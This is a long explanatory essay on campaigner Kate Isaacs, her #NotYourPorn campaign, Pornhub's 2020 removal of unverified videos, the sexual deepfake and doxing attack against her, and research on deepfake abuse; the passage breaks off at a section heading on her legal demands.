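# Kate Isaacs's public testimony about being the target of a sexual deepfake

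## Isaacs, #NotYourPorn and the removal of videos from Pornhub

Kate Isaacs is a British campaigner against image-based sexual abuse, the taking, making or sharing of intimate images of someone without consent, or the threat to share them. In 2019 she founded #NotYourPorn, a campaign to hold pornography companies to account for such images on their sites. In December 2020 Pornhub, one of the most visited websites in the world, took most of its videos offline. Isaacs was among those who had pressed it to act. Someone then posted a sexual deepfake of her on Twitter. A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video that uses software to depict a real person without their consent. Threats and doxing followed. Doxing is publishing someone's private details, such as an address, to expose them to harassment. Isaacs first spoke publicly about the experience in October 2022, in the BBC's *Deepfaked*.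 She assumed that whoever was behind the video resented her campaigning and what had happened to Pornhub.

### What the campaign first asked for

#NotYourPorn began with a theft. As Isaacs explained in Cheap Chat's *#NotYourPorn*, a podcast episode, her friend's intimate videos turned up on an adult website, without the friend's knowledge, after a hack of an iCloud account (Apple's online storage service). Isaacs argues that people should call this sexual abuse and drop the phrase "revenge porn". Her friend's case makes the point fairly well, since a hacker need not know the woman at all, let alone have a grudge against her. The campaign's mission statement, which the allied campaign #MyImageMyChoice reprinted, opens by denying that "leaked sex tapes" are a genre and ends by demanding that consent come before profit.

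The fullest account of #NotYourPorn's early demands is an interview that Isaacs gave to Glamour in 2020, a year after the campaign launched in May 2019. Her main demand was a regulator, because no public body was responsible for holding the commercial porn industry to account. She said the existing law on sharing intimate images applied to the individual who shared them but not to the company that hosted them and made money from them. She also pointed to Pornhub's own categories, some of which advertised videos as leaked, stolen or secretly filmed. The industry presented these as fantasy, but in her view a site could not tell which of the videos were consensual.

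She also wanted sites to catch non-consensual videos before anyone could watch them, because Pornhub's download button let any visitor save a copy, which could be uploaded again from another account after the original was removed. Glamour reported the case of a woman it called Aysha, whose private photos and videos were stolen by a hacker. Pornhub took them down only after she falsely claimed to have been under age in them, and within days somebody had uploaded them again.

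Pornhub responded to this with human moderators and fingerprinting, and Isaacs had a low opinion of both. Fingerprinting software computes a digital signature for a known video and compares new uploads against it. Isaacs said that victims needed the original footage to register a video, that most didn't have it, and that many couldn't work out how to use the system. Pornhub reportedly told #NotYourPorn in the summer of 2019 that it had twelve people moderating its content.

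That number reached the public through the campaign, and Pornhub spoke to Glamour only of an "extensive team" working around the clock. By Pornhub's own count, which the BBC repeated in December 2020 in *Pornhub removes all user-uploaded videos amid legality row*, users uploaded more than 6.83 million videos in 2019, with a combined viewing time of 169 years. That is 169 hours of video every hour. Twelve people working without a break would each have had to review about fourteen hours of video per hour, and even 120 people could not have watched everything at normal speed. Executives of MindGeek, Pornhub's parent company, nevertheless told the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee that human moderators viewed every piece of content. *Ensuring the Protection of Privacy and Reputation on Platforms such as Pornhub*, the committee's report, records that when members asked how, chief operating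 officer David Tassillo replied that studio videos come with identity papers and release forms, and that moderators can flip through solo videos from verified models more quickly.

### Ten days in December 2020

On 4 December 2020 the New York Times published *The Children of Pornhub*, a column about children and adults whose abuse had ended up on the site. Kristof (2020) described Pornhub as "infested" with rape videos and told of a missing 15-year-old whose mother found her there in 58 videos. He also asked why banks, search engines and card companies still supported the business.

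Vice's *Pornhub Just Purged All Unverified Content From the Platform* reports that Mastercard and Visa opened investigations on Monday 7 December, and that Pornhub changed its rules the next day. Until then anyone could open an account and post a video. The site now barred uploads from users whose identity it had not verified, and it disabled most downloads. Verification at that point required only a selfie of the user holding a sheet of paper with the username and the site's name handwritten on it. Pornhub promised a stricter process for the new year.

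Despite Pornhub's new rules, Mastercard ended the use of its cards on the site on Thursday 10 December, saying its own investigation had confirmed breaches of its standards on unlawful conduct. Visa suspended its service the same day, before its inquiry had finished, as Fortune (2020) reported. Pornhub called the decisions "exceptionally disappointing" and complained that they came two days after it had tightened its rules.

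On Monday 14 December Pornhub applied the upload rule retroactively, suspending every existing video that did not come from a content partner (typically a studio) or a member of its Model Program, the scheme for verified performers. The site's search bar had shown a count of 13.5 million videos on Sunday evening. Vice saw 4.7 million at nine on Monday morning, and the count then rose briefly to 7.2 million. By the afternoon it had fallen to 2.9 million, nearly four-fifths below Sunday's figure, and a company representative told BuzzFeed News that the process was complete.

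Pornhub removed the videos from view and described them as suspended until it could verify them. In February 2021, Tassillo told the Canadian committee that the company had deleted none of them, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

### How much of it was the campaign's doing

The BBC said Isaacs's activism "contributed" to the removal. Similarly, inews' *The world of deep fake porn* (2022) describes her as "part of a campaign" and says her leadership of #NotYourPorn "helped lead" to the result. The campaign's own side has made a stronger claim. One Young World's *Elena Michael*, a profile of another #NotYourPorn campaigner, credits the movement's investigation with the Sunday Times for "leading to the site deleting 80% of its content".

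The percentage is about right. The causal claim is harder to accept, because the Sunday Times published its findings in November 2019, thirteen months before the removal. The findings did lead Unilever, whose shaving brand had advertised on Pornhub, to promise that none of its brands would advertise on a porn site again, as the BBC's *Dollar Shave Club owner to stop porn site adverts* reported. Pornhub disputed the newspaper's claims, and unverified uploads continued for another year. But the episode showed that companies would stop doing business with Pornhub if somebody showed them what was on it, and the same kind of pressure worked on a much larger scale in December 2020.

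Many others were also pressing Pornhub to change. The BBC's Thomas Fabbri noted in *Pornhub bans user uploads after abuse allegations* that adult performers had been asking for some of these changes for years, because free uploading and downloading let pirated copies of their work spread along with stolen and illegal videos. Some of the same performers then lost half their income when card companies stopped handling Pornhub payments. The American religious group Exodus Cry ran a campaign called Traffickinghub, which Kristof's column cited, and celebrated the removal as progress in its own fight, according to Christianity Today. The group wanted the site taken down altogether, while Isaacs was asking for regulation.

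Pornhub blamed Exodus Cry and another American group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and left #NotYourPorn out of its statement. Little can be inferred from this, because a company accused of hosting abuse has every reason to pick opponents who want to abolish pornography and to present the dispute as one about censorship.

The card companies look like the strongest single cause. Prospect judged that Mastercard, not regulation, had likely forced Pornhub to change, and some survivors who testified in Canada also said that MindGeek acted only when large companies stopped doing business with it. MindGeek denied this. In the House of Commons ethics committee's *Evidence* (2021), its chief executive, Feras Antoon, told members that the company had hired a New York law firm in April 2020 to recommend better procedures and had been preparing the changes ever since. That may well be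 true, and it would explain how Pornhub could bring in new rules four days after the column, but it doesn't explain well why the upload ban came one day after the card companies began to investigate and the mass suspension came four days after they left.

In their coverage that week, Vice, BuzzFeed News and Axios (*Pornhub's video purge poses a legal riddle*, 2020) all connected the removal with Kristof's column and the card companies, and none mentioned the British campaign. So "contributed" seems about right, if it means that #NotYourPorn was one of several groups that had made the problem hard to ignore before the New York Times took it up. Calling the removal Isaacs's victory overstates her role. People angry about the missing videos could still hold her responsible, and she believes they did.

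The campaign also did not get most of what it had asked for. Pornhub removed the free download button and ended anonymous uploading. But its new rule was company policy that no regulator enforced, and it required checks on the person who posted a video but not on the people who appeared in it. Laila Mickelwait, who led Traffickinghub, made that objection to the Canadian committee. British campaigners were still demanding checks on the people shown in March 2026, when UK Feminista (2026) gathered MPs and charities outside Parliament to call for a law making porn sites verify their age and consent.

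### Ten million unverified videos

Pornhub chose which videos to remove by who had uploaded them, and nobody had determined how many were illegal. Some coverage of Isaacs's case wrongly describes them all as abuse videos. Metro's *Deepfake porn wreck lives* (2022), for example, reports that her movement succeeded in removing "10 million" non-consensual and child abuse videos from Pornhub. The number is roughly correct, since Tassillo put it at nine to ten million and the search-bar figures give a little over ten million.

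A Canadian MP, Arnold Viersen, likewise told Antoon at the hearing that the removed content was illegal. "No. I said unverified uploaders," Antoon answered, according to openparliament.ca. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his answer matches the rule Pornhub had announced in December and what reporters knew of the videos. Many were not pornography. People had used the site to post memes, pirated feature films and a bootleg recording of the musical *Hamilton*. Kristof himself thought that a great majority of each year's new uploads probably showed consenting adults. He objected that many did not, and that neither Pornhub nor anyone else could say how many, because nobody can reliably tell a 14-year-old from an 18-year-old on video.

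The only firm figure available does not settle the question either. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, confirmed 118 instances on Pornhub between January 2017 and October 2019. Pornhub compared this with the 84 million instances that Facebook had reported on its own platform to argue that it was being singled out. In *Pornhub* (2020), the foundation's chair, Andrew Puddephatt, objected to that use of the data. His analysts check every report themselves, and if the person shown might be an adult, they cannot act without proof, such as police evidence. Facebook's reports of suspected abuse go to an American body with a wider remit. The figure of 118 therefore counts only cases confirmed under a strict test, and it excludes adults filmed or shown without their consent, who were #NotYourPorn's first concern.

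The suspended videos certainly included abuse. Vice reported that after Pornhub removed the official channel of Girls Do Porn, a company whose owners faced federal sex trafficking charges, other videos from the company stayed up through unverified accounts. The case also shows that verification guarantees little, because Pornhub had kept hosting Girls Do Porn as an official content partner while 22 women were suing Girls Do Porn for fraud.

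### Leaked videos and face swaps

All of #NotYourPorn's first demands were about real footage. A leaked video records something that happened, and someone has taken it or passed it on against the wishes of the person in it. That person may remember the recording and can at least try to keep the file safe. Isaacs took a similar precaution. She told Metro that before her first television appearance for the campaign, she went through her phone and deleted any pictures that someone could use against her.

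The sexual deepfake that someone made of Isaacs was a face swap. A face-swapped video puts the targeted person's face on real sexual footage of somebody else, usually a porn performer, who has not agreed to this use of it either. Guarding or deleting her own files could not have protected Isaacs, because the footage was never of her.

Deepfake software uses ordinary footage of a person to model how their face looks from different angles and with different expressions. It then draws that face over the performer's in each frame, matching the movements of the performer's head. More footage generally gives a better likeness, and clear, well-lit video of someone looking towards the camera works especially well, though by 2022 cruder versions needed only a single photograph. The footage can come from a holiday clip, a recorded video call or a television interview, and Isaacs had given a number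 of television interviews while campaigning against Pornhub.

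## What Isaacs says happened

Isaacs says that whoever attacked her online used those television interviews to make the deepfake. In October 2022, nearly two years after the attack, she described it to the BBC, Metro and inews, the website of the i newspaper. The three versions agree on the main events but differ on how many videos there were and how quickly she realised the fake wasn't real footage of her. Only one dates the attack more precisely than by year.

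### From the first tweet to the doxing

Isaacs was scrolling through Twitter one evening when she found the video in her notifications. The person who posted it had tagged her. She told the BBC that panic washed over her and that she felt the video was going to go everywhere.

At first Isaacs thought the video was real footage of her. She told Metro that she tried to work out when someone could have filmed her and whether she had agreed to it, and that having no memory of it frightened her. When she watched more carefully, she saw that the body was not hers. This was only a limited relief, because other people who saw the video did not know that.

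The tweet also contained a false story about Isaacs. In the post, which the BBC reproduces, the writer called her an "anti-porn crusader" and claimed that she wanted to get rid of porn because she feared her own tape would come out. There was no tape, and #NotYourPorn was not trying to abolish porn. But the story gave people who knew about the campaign a reason to believe the video, and it was hard to rebut because any attempt by Isaacs to have the video removed would have fitted the story too. She told inews that a lot of people found it believable.

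Under the video, people left streams of abuse and threatened Isaacs with sexual violence. Someone also published her home and work addresses there. She told the BBC that this was when she understood that she was in real danger and that the commenters were not just "mouthing off". She began to wonder who knew where she lived, and whether she knew the person behind the video.

A colleague reported the video, the comments and the addresses to Twitter, which took them all down. The BBC does not say how long this took. What Twitter removed is also slightly unclear, because the BBC's and Metro's articles describe a video on Twitter, but the BBC's caption to the tweet describes a link to the video. If the video was hosted on another site, Twitter could remove only the link. Either way, anyone who had saved a copy could post it again, and Isaacs said there was nothing she could do to get the video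 off the internet.

### Freezing, withdrawing and coming back

Isaacs had supported other people in the same position and knew what they should do. The BBC printed #NotYourPorn's advice below its article. Victims should first collect evidence by downloading the video and recording dates, usernames and web addresses, and keep it all in a password-protected folder. They should report the accounts to the platform only after doing this, and should also contact the police and find support. The order matters because the platform may remove the victim's proof when it removes a post. The campaign acknowledges that it can feel wrong to save a copy of a video they want erased.

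Isaacs followed none of this advice. She froze. She told the BBC that "Kate the campaigner" was strong and showed no vulnerability, while she herself was really scared. Her colleague made the reports to Twitter. Somebody probably kept a copy of the tweet, since the BBC reproduced it in 2022. None of the three interviews mentions a report to the police.

After the doxing, strangers who had threatened Isaacs knew where to find her, and she was afraid to go out. She told inews that she did not want to be alone or to walk home, which in winter meant walking in the dark. She told Metro that even a five-minute walk home was too much. The BBC reports that the attack also affected her health and her ability to trust other people.

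According to inews, Isaacs also deleted her Twitter account and felt her world shrink. Leaving Twitter got her away from the abuse, but she also lost a place where she could answer the story about the tape. She came to believe that the attackers wanted to silence her as well as humiliate her. She told the BBC that she stepped back from campaigning and questioned whether she could go on speaking out about misogyny. She returned because she realised she cared too much to walk away. It is unclear from the interviews how long she was gone.

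The interviews give different weight to her silence and her return to campaigning. The inews article focuses on the attempt to silence her and says explicitly that it worked. The BBC ends with Isaacs more determined than before, and Metro also reports her decision to carry on. These are probably two stages of the same story, since she was campaigning again by the time she spoke to any of them.

### The BBC Three programme

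Isaacs first told the story in connection with *Deepfake Porn: Could You Be Next?*, a BBC Three documentary. Entertainment Daily gives its broadcast date as Friday 21 October 2022, at 9 pm. The BBC published its written report the same day. ATV Today's *Jess Davies explores the world of ‘deepfake porn’ for BBC Three* had announced the programme for Monday 12 September, so Isaacs had presumably recorded her part by then, several weeks before the newspapers published her account.

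The presenter, Jess Davies, is a Welsh broadcaster and campaigner who worked as a glamour model from the age of 18. Entertainment Daily reports that fraudsters stole her topless photographs and used them in fake profiles to con men out of money, which she investigated in an earlier BBC Three film, *When Nudes Are Stolen*. In the Metro article, Davies said that she at least knew her pictures existed, while the target of a deepfake has no say in whether such pictures exist.

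For the film, Davies interviewed Isaacs and two other targets of sexual deepfakes: Lauren Book, a Florida state senator, and a woman called Dina, who had no public role. Metro reports that Dina discovered that a colleague she respected had commissioned sexual deepfakes of her. Isaacs, by contrast, could connect the attack with something she had done in public.

Davies also spoke to a man who makes sexual deepfakes to order and to the owner of a large website that hosts them. Both argued that a fake does little harm, but Isaacs disagreed. The BBC says neither man is understood to have been involved in the video of her. To show how easy the technology had become to use, Davies made a deepfake clip of herself with a phone app in about eight seconds.

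The film stayed in use after its first broadcast. TV Guide's *Deepfake Porn* names Simon Rawles as its director and lists a repeat on U&W at 2 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Hachette's *Jess Davies*, a publisher's biography, says the film was used to lobby the British government to criminalise sexual deepfakes. However, a publisher has reason to present its author's work favourably, and the biography doesn't name the lobbyists or the politicians they approached. Televisual reports that Davies later went undercover for a 2026 BBC Three documentary about men who film women with hidden cameras.

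### Later appearances and retellings

Isaacs told the story again in an interview with MailOnline, the Daily Mail's website. Other newspapers quoted the interview in 2023. She also appears in a documentary that the German international broadcaster DW began showing on 4 March 2024. Her case is the only individual one on DW's web page for the broadcast, *Non-Consensual Porn* (2024).

The documentary appears to be a year older than the broadcast. The distributor Autentic's page for *AI's Dark Side* (2023) describes a 30-minute film by Nicole Krättli in much the same words as DW, and the German title it gives also appears in DW's picture label. A catalogue entry from McIntyre (2023) lists the Swiss media company NZZ as the film's production agency, and DW credits its pictures to NZZ's documentary series. So DW and Autentic are almost certainly describing the same film under two English titles,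 and Isaacs probably gave only one interview for it.

Newspaper articles that agree on a detail may also be repeating a single remark by Isaacs. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists eight reports on her case, four of which are retellings. The Daily Mail's *Deepfake porn wrecks lives* (2022) condenses the Metro interview and refers readers to Metro for the rest. The Mirror's *My stomach dropped after I saw internet clip with my face* (2023) and the Daily Star's *Sicko imposed my face on sex scene* (2023) both take their quotations about the discovery from the Mail. The Mirror's *The real women whose faces have been used by AI* (2024) reuses the same interview, after sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had spread online.

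### One video or several, seconds or minutes

The BBC and Metro describe one video. Isaacs told inews about a longer series of posts, in which people first edited her face from photographs into pornographic pictures and then used her media interviews to make "deepfake videos". The accounts do not necessarily conflict, because the BBC and Metro concentrate on her discovery of one video, while she described the whole attack to inews.

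The order of events is harder to reconcile. If Isaacs had already seen doctored pictures of herself, she would have had good reason to suspect the video was fake too, but in every version she at first believes it is real. The simplest explanation is that she saw the pictures only later, perhaps when she or her colleague looked through what people had posted. Nobody seems to have asked her about this in print.

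The accounts differ more on how long she believed the video was real. She told inews that it took her "a couple of seconds" to realise that the body was not hers. In the MailOnline interview, as The Mirror quotes it, she said the fake was so convincing that she needed a few minutes. The Daily Star wrote "several minutes" in its article and "ages" in its headline. Metro and the BBC give no length of time.

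Some of this is tabloid exaggeration, but Isaacs herself gave the first two figures. She may have meant different things by them, since a person can notice within seconds that something is wrong with a video but need minutes to be certain, particularly in a panic. It is also quite possible that she did not remember exactly how long it took.

The difference bears on how good the fake was. A video that fooled Isaacs herself for several minutes would probably fool almost anyone, but a careful viewer might have spotted one that fooled her for only two seconds. In the BBC's wording, which falls somewhere between the two, Isaacs could see that somebody had laid her face over a performer's, but the result was convincing enough for her to worry that others would miss it. That worry does not depend on how long the video fooled her, because she knows her own body and past far better than a stranger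 on Twitter does.

Some later accounts are also vaguer about where the footage came from. The BBC traces it to television interviews from her campaign, and she said much the same to inews. In 2023 The Mirror described it only as "innocent footage taken from the internet", and the following year it wrote of completely unrelated images. These accounts can all be true, since television interviews end up online, but the vaguer wording omits that the attackers used appearances in which she had argued against this kind of abuse.

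### When it happened

The AI Incident Database files the case under 21 October 2022, the date of the BBC's report. In a note on the entry, *Kate Isaacs, Advocate Against Image-Based Abuse, Reports Being Deepfaked*, its editors write that the timing remains unclear and that the video reportedly dates from 2020. Sorting the database by date therefore puts the case in the wrong year. This makes the video look like a product of the quick phone apps in Davies's film, although no interview identifies the software used.

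The entry's automatic classification can also mislead, because it lists AI as the main cause of the harm. According to the more sensible written summary on the same page, an unknown Twitter user deployed the technology against her.

The interviews allow a better estimate of the date. Metro and The Mirror both date the video to 2020, and inews dates it to late 2020, when Isaacs was "on a high" after Pornhub removed millions of videos. She remembers that it was winter. Pornhub suspended the videos on 14 December. If the deepfake appeared after that but still in 2020, it dates from the second half of December, about 22 months before she spoke about it publicly.

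This is an inference that depends on two recollections from long after the event. No interview gives a day or month, and the tweet as the BBC shows it does not establish the date. The series of posts she described to inews could also have begun before the video she found, or continued into January 2021.

### The motive

Isaacs's explanation of the attack depends on the date. She told the BBC she assumed the person behind the video was annoyed because she had "taken away their porn". In the Metro interview, she described the deepfake and the threats as a punishment designed to fit her supposed crime. If the video had appeared in the summer of 2020, the removal could not have provoked it.

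Isaacs saw the video, the abuse and her own addresses on Twitter herself, and she knows better than anyone how they affected her. The tweet is evidence independent of her memory, and it shows that its writer attacked her as a campaigner and wanted to discredit the campaign. But it does not mention Pornhub or any missing videos, and someone who disliked #NotYourPorn could have written it at any time after the launch in 2019. Isaacs's view that the attack was revenge for the removal is a plausible inference from the timing.

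The Mirror and the Daily Star both report that Isaacs never found out who made the video. More than one person may have been involved. Metro refers to "the perpetrators" and inews to an "organised" attack, but neither article offers evidence that the people involved knew each other. One person could have made the video, another written the tweet, and a third found the addresses, each for a different reason. The person who posted the video may even have paid for it, since the BBC found online forums where people order sexual deepfakes of women they know.

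## Whether a fake image does real harm

Two men defended sexual deepfakes in the BBC Three film. One, whom the BBC calls Gorkem, lived in south-east England. He had started by making deepfakes of celebrities, moved on to women he was attracted to, including colleagues he barely knew, and then began taking commissions. The other ran what was then the largest website for sexual deepfakes, with about 13 million visitors a month.

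### The makers' defence

Neither man set out a complete argument, but their remarks, as the BBC and Metro report them, fit together into one:

1. The image is not real. In the site owner's words, "it's a fantasy".
2. Nobody is deceived, as long as the person who posts the fake does not pass it off as genuine.
3. A woman who does suffer from it can say that it is not her and, as Gorkem put it, "get on with their day".
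4. Celebrities, influencers and politicians are used to bad publicity and can brush it off.

The site owner concluded that he did not need anyone's consent, but he was assuming that consent matters only when something would do harm without it. His premise that viewers are not deceived also conflicts with Gorkem's advice that a woman announce that a video is fake, since she would need to do so only if some viewers thought it was real.

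The site owner also told the BBC that deepfaking "ordinary" women was a red line for him. But a fake of an ordinary woman is as unreal as a fake of an actress, so if unreality made consent unnecessary, he would not need a red line. His defence therefore depends on the claim that famous women can cope. He was not entirely sure of that claim, and admitted that part of him was "in denial about the impact on women". Gorkem accepted that some women could suffer psychological harm.

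### Isaacs's replies

Isaacs told Metro that the makers' view was "probably one of the most ridiculous things I've ever heard". She complains that somebody used her identity without her consent, and that this use was real even though the video was fake.

In 2020 Channel 4 broadcast a deepfake of the Queen dancing, and few people would call that abuse, whether or not she had agreed to it. Sophie Maddocks, who studies image-based sexual abuse at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reissman in an interview for *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving* that there is nothing inherently bad about fake erotic images, and that the harm comes from making and distributing them without the consent of the person shown. Isaacs takes a similar view, calling sexual deepfakes a form of sexual violence even though nobody touches the victim.

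She also replies that people may believe the fake. The site owner partly conceded this when he told the BBC that it was no longer easy to know whether an image had been manipulated. Viewers tend to overrate their ability to spot a fake. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a 2022 survey in which 57% of respondents were confident that they could tell a deepfake from an authentic video, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes research in which the great majority of people could not, even after a warning. A woman's denial is more specific than a general warning because it identifies one video, but viewers who cannot check it have to take her word for it.

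Isaacs also argues that sexual images damage women's reputations and that women can lose their jobs over them. Her examples, leaked nudes and women filmed in compromising positions, involve real images, and she does not say that she or anyone else lost a job because of a deepfake. Still, an employer who believes a fake will presumably treat it like a real video.

Isaacs rejects the "weird separation" of a virtual world from the real one. Her fear of walking home is good evidence for her view, though a defender of the video's makers could blame that fear on the threats and doxing rather than the video. These causes are hard to separate in her case because people posted the threats underneath the video.

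### The celebrity rule

Some of the people targeted on the site were not famous, so the claim that famous women can cope does not apply to them. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, defined as people with more than 100,000 followers on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch, or more than 200,000 on TikTok. In late 2023 Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public data and looked up the 1,942 people who appeared in its videos most often. They found that 271, or 14%, fell far below these thresholds, and that 29 had no online presence. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters with little or no following.

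The true share could be higher, since the researchers did not look up the less frequent targets. It could also be lower, because some women may have deleted their accounts after the videos appeared, as Isaacs did with her Twitter account. The proportion was much larger on an anonymous forum where people exchange fake nudes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that 53% of the images and 60% of the videos there showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier research missed them, according to the paper, because fakes of private individuals rarely leave the thread where they were first posted.

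Nor is it clear that a public role helps much. Isaacs had one and expected an attack, and she still froze.

The site closed in May 2025 after permanently losing a "critical service provider" and data, according to its last notice (quoted in Michigan Public, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). By late 2023 it had held about 43,000 videos, roughly twice as many as the BBC reported in 2022. *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* (Patriquin, 2025) notes that CBC News traced the site to a man in Canada. The BBC had described its interviewee as based in the United States, so he may have misled the BBC, or the site may have had more than one operator.

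The closure did not reduce the trade as a whole. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined three other forums up to September 2025. They used the activity in each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how many sexual deepfakes people would have posted there if the site had stayed open and the US Congress had not passed a law against such images that spring. On all three forums, people posted at least as many as the estimate, and usually more. On one forum, the growth began before the closure, so migration from the closed site cannot explain all of it.

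### A labelled fake, and a fake that nobody shares

The site owner's case is strongest when a sexual deepfake is clearly labelled and every viewer knows it is fake. Isaacs's argument about belief then no longer applies, and neither does most of her argument about reputation. Her objection to the use of her identity still applies, and so does the humiliation, which does not seem to require a convincing picture. Davies told Metro that even an unrealistic fake is enough to make someone feel shame, and Han and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that the harm to targets does not depend on how realistic the fake is. People who want to harass a woman can also send her a labelled fake as easily as an unlabelled one.

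The objection that cartoonists humiliate politicians every day without their consent is a fair answer to a complaint about hurt feelings. It is a weaker answer to Isaacs's claim about sexual consent, because people ordinarily think sexual consent matters whether or not its absence causes distress. A label marking an image as fake is also easy to lose, since it is usually on the website or in the caption, and anyone can copy the file without it. Whoever tweeted the video of Isaacs went further and presented it as her own secret tape.

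The maker of a deepfake might show it to nobody, as Gorkem may have done with the ones he made of his colleagues. He told the BBC that it felt odd to walk into work afterwards, but he could act as if nothing were wrong. If the women never found out, nobody believed anything false about them, no employer reacted and no stranger threatened them. Of Isaacs's replies, only the one about identity and consent applies to such a case.

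The site owner's word "fantasy" best fits a fake that its maker keeps private, since it resembles a daydream. Unlike a daydream, a file can reach other people, as the videos of Isaacs's friend did. But a risk of harm is not yet harm, and the risk ends if the maker deletes the file. Apart from that risk, the wrong is closer to voyeurism. A man who secretly watches a woman undress has wronged her even if she never learns of it, though some philosophers would hesitate to say he has harmed her. Isaacs's argument works here as a claim that the woman is wronged, but it works as a claim that she is harmed only if she finds out or someone else sees the file. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, left private fakes out of the crimes it proposed in 2022.

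Isaacs told Metro about a colleague of Dina's who commissioned fake images of her. Isaacs said he wanted to fantasise about Dina "in the most real way possible" and could do so without her consent. The fantasy was not quite private, though, because whoever made the images had also seen them, and Dina found out.

### Whether the aim was to silence her

Isaacs's withdrawal shows that the attack silenced her for a time, even though she later returned. She believes the attack was meant to silence her, but her withdrawal and return don't establish that intent.

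Maddocks's analysis in inews supports Isaacs. Maddocks says that people usually use these videos to discredit or shame their targets, typically women who speak out against imbalances of power or speak in public at all. She told Reissman that the choice of targets shows this purpose. Her claim is doubtful as a general rule. On the site that Han and colleagues studied, 58% of the most frequent targets were actors and 30% were musicians, while only about 2% were political figures. Buyers there who requested videos wrote about sexual gratification and power, and some saw themselves as contributing to a community. Many probably never expected the woman to see the result.

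The person who tweeted the video of Isaacs clearly expected it to harm her, since somebody who only wanted to watch it would have had no reason to tag her. The tag, the false story and the doxing together are much clearer evidence of intimidation than the video alone would be. It is harder to say whether the aim was to stop her campaigning or simply to punish her.

Cara Hunter, a Northern Irish politician, had less chance to withdraw. In April 2022, a few weeks before she won a seat in the Northern Ireland Assembly, a pornographic video that appeared to show her spread on Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp. She estimates that tens of thousands of people saw it. Two days after it began to spread, a man stopped her in the street, mentioned the video and asked her for sex. She had to keep knocking on strangers' doors for votes, and felt that everybody believed the video was real. She also felt unable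 to speak about it publicly, because she thought the person behind it wanted her to.

Hunter does not know whether someone made the video with deepfake software or searched pornography for a performer who looked like her. This hardly matters to the makers' defence, because the video was not of her in either case. She could truthfully have said so, but a denial would have told more voters that the video existed. Hunter was also a politician, one of the people the site owner expected to brush it off. Her case supports Isaacs's point about life offline better than Isaacs's own does, because inews reports no doxing of her that could explain what happened in the street.

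Larger surveys suggest that abuse drives women out of public discussion, but they provide little evidence about deepfakes in particular. Euronews (2026) reported on a UN study of women in public life in which more than 40% had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19% had pulled back from speaking out professionally. Only 6% had been the subject of deepfakes or manipulated images, so most of the women who held back must have been reacting to, or trying to avoid, other kinds of abuse.

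### Fifty members of the European Parliament

For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation tried to count the politicians affected. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, the researchers used Google to search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women in public life. They sorted the results by type without downloading any sexual images. They found 50 members, of whom four were men and 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

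The total covers very different findings, and one member can appear in several rows:

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery that was online at the time | 8 |
| A page about the member with a link to an app that makes fake nudes | 22 |
| A working result under the member's name, such as a request in a forum | 11 |
| A search result whose content has gone or may never have existed | 37 |
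| A search result from a website that the authorities have shut down | 26 |

All eight members in the top row are women, or about one woman in 35. The researchers found no live fake of the other 42 members. Some of them had surely been targets, but a site may also list a politician's name to attract search traffic. Shultz and colleagues therefore describe the 50 as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, and most of them fall under "associated with". The search could not find images that were posted without a name, shared in private chat groups or kept private by their makers. It also did not measure how many people saw an image or how it affected the woman.

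An earlier audit of the EU's 27 national parliaments has the same limits. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for 5,872 names on 160 websites and found 138 women and nine men. Rochel (2026), in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*, calls all 147 targets in her headline, but reports that the search led directly to fake images or videos in only 38 cases. Shultz also tested the method on 100 invented names. Seven turned out to belong to real porn performers, and the rest produced nothing. That rate is about the same as the audit's main result of one woman in fourteen, although a person reading the results can usually tell a performer's page from a politician's.

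The difference between women and men is too large for errors of this kind to explain. About one in 500 male members of the national parliaments were found, and eight of the nine men appeared only in search results that led to nothing. Women who were ministers or party leaders were more exposed than other women. Shultz and colleagues think such patterns suggest that the aim is to push women out of public roles. They may be right, but prominent women also have more photographs online and more people searching for their names.

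### What the percentages count

In 2022 the BBC reported that 96% of all deepfakes were non-consensual porn. The figure comes from the company Deeptrace, which in 2019 counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic.

In a newer industry count, published in 2023, Home Security Heroes put the pornographic share of deepfake videos at 98% and the share of women among the victims at 99%, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). *Behind the Deepfake* gives the count's total as 95,820 videos, a rise of 550% since 2019. That percentage is almost exactly the difference between this total and Deeptrace's, so it seems to compare two companies' counts, which may not have covered the same websites. The European Digital Media Observatory still quotes the 98% as a "widely cited estimate". Both counts leave out still images. People now make AI videos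 of every kind, so the pornographic share may well have fallen since 2023 even if the number of sexual deepfakes has grown.

Isaacs told Metro that "probably around 60%" of the content on mainstream porn sites appears to be non-consensual. She called this a rough estimate, and it includes staged scenes, such as adult performers in school uniform or acting out rape fantasies, so it doesn't measure how many of the people in the videos had not agreed to take part. Isaacs regards deepfakes as another product of an industry that sells the idea of women doing things against their will. But her case against deepfake makers depends on whether the real person consented, and the performers in a staged scene may well have done so.

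## What Isaacs asked of the law, and what changed

In her 2022 interviews, Isaacs described the attack and asked for changes in the law. Parliament was then considering the Online Safety Bill, which would give Ofcom, the British communications regulator, power over websites that exposed British users to harm. Ministers had repeatedly revised and shelved it.

### Her demands in 2022

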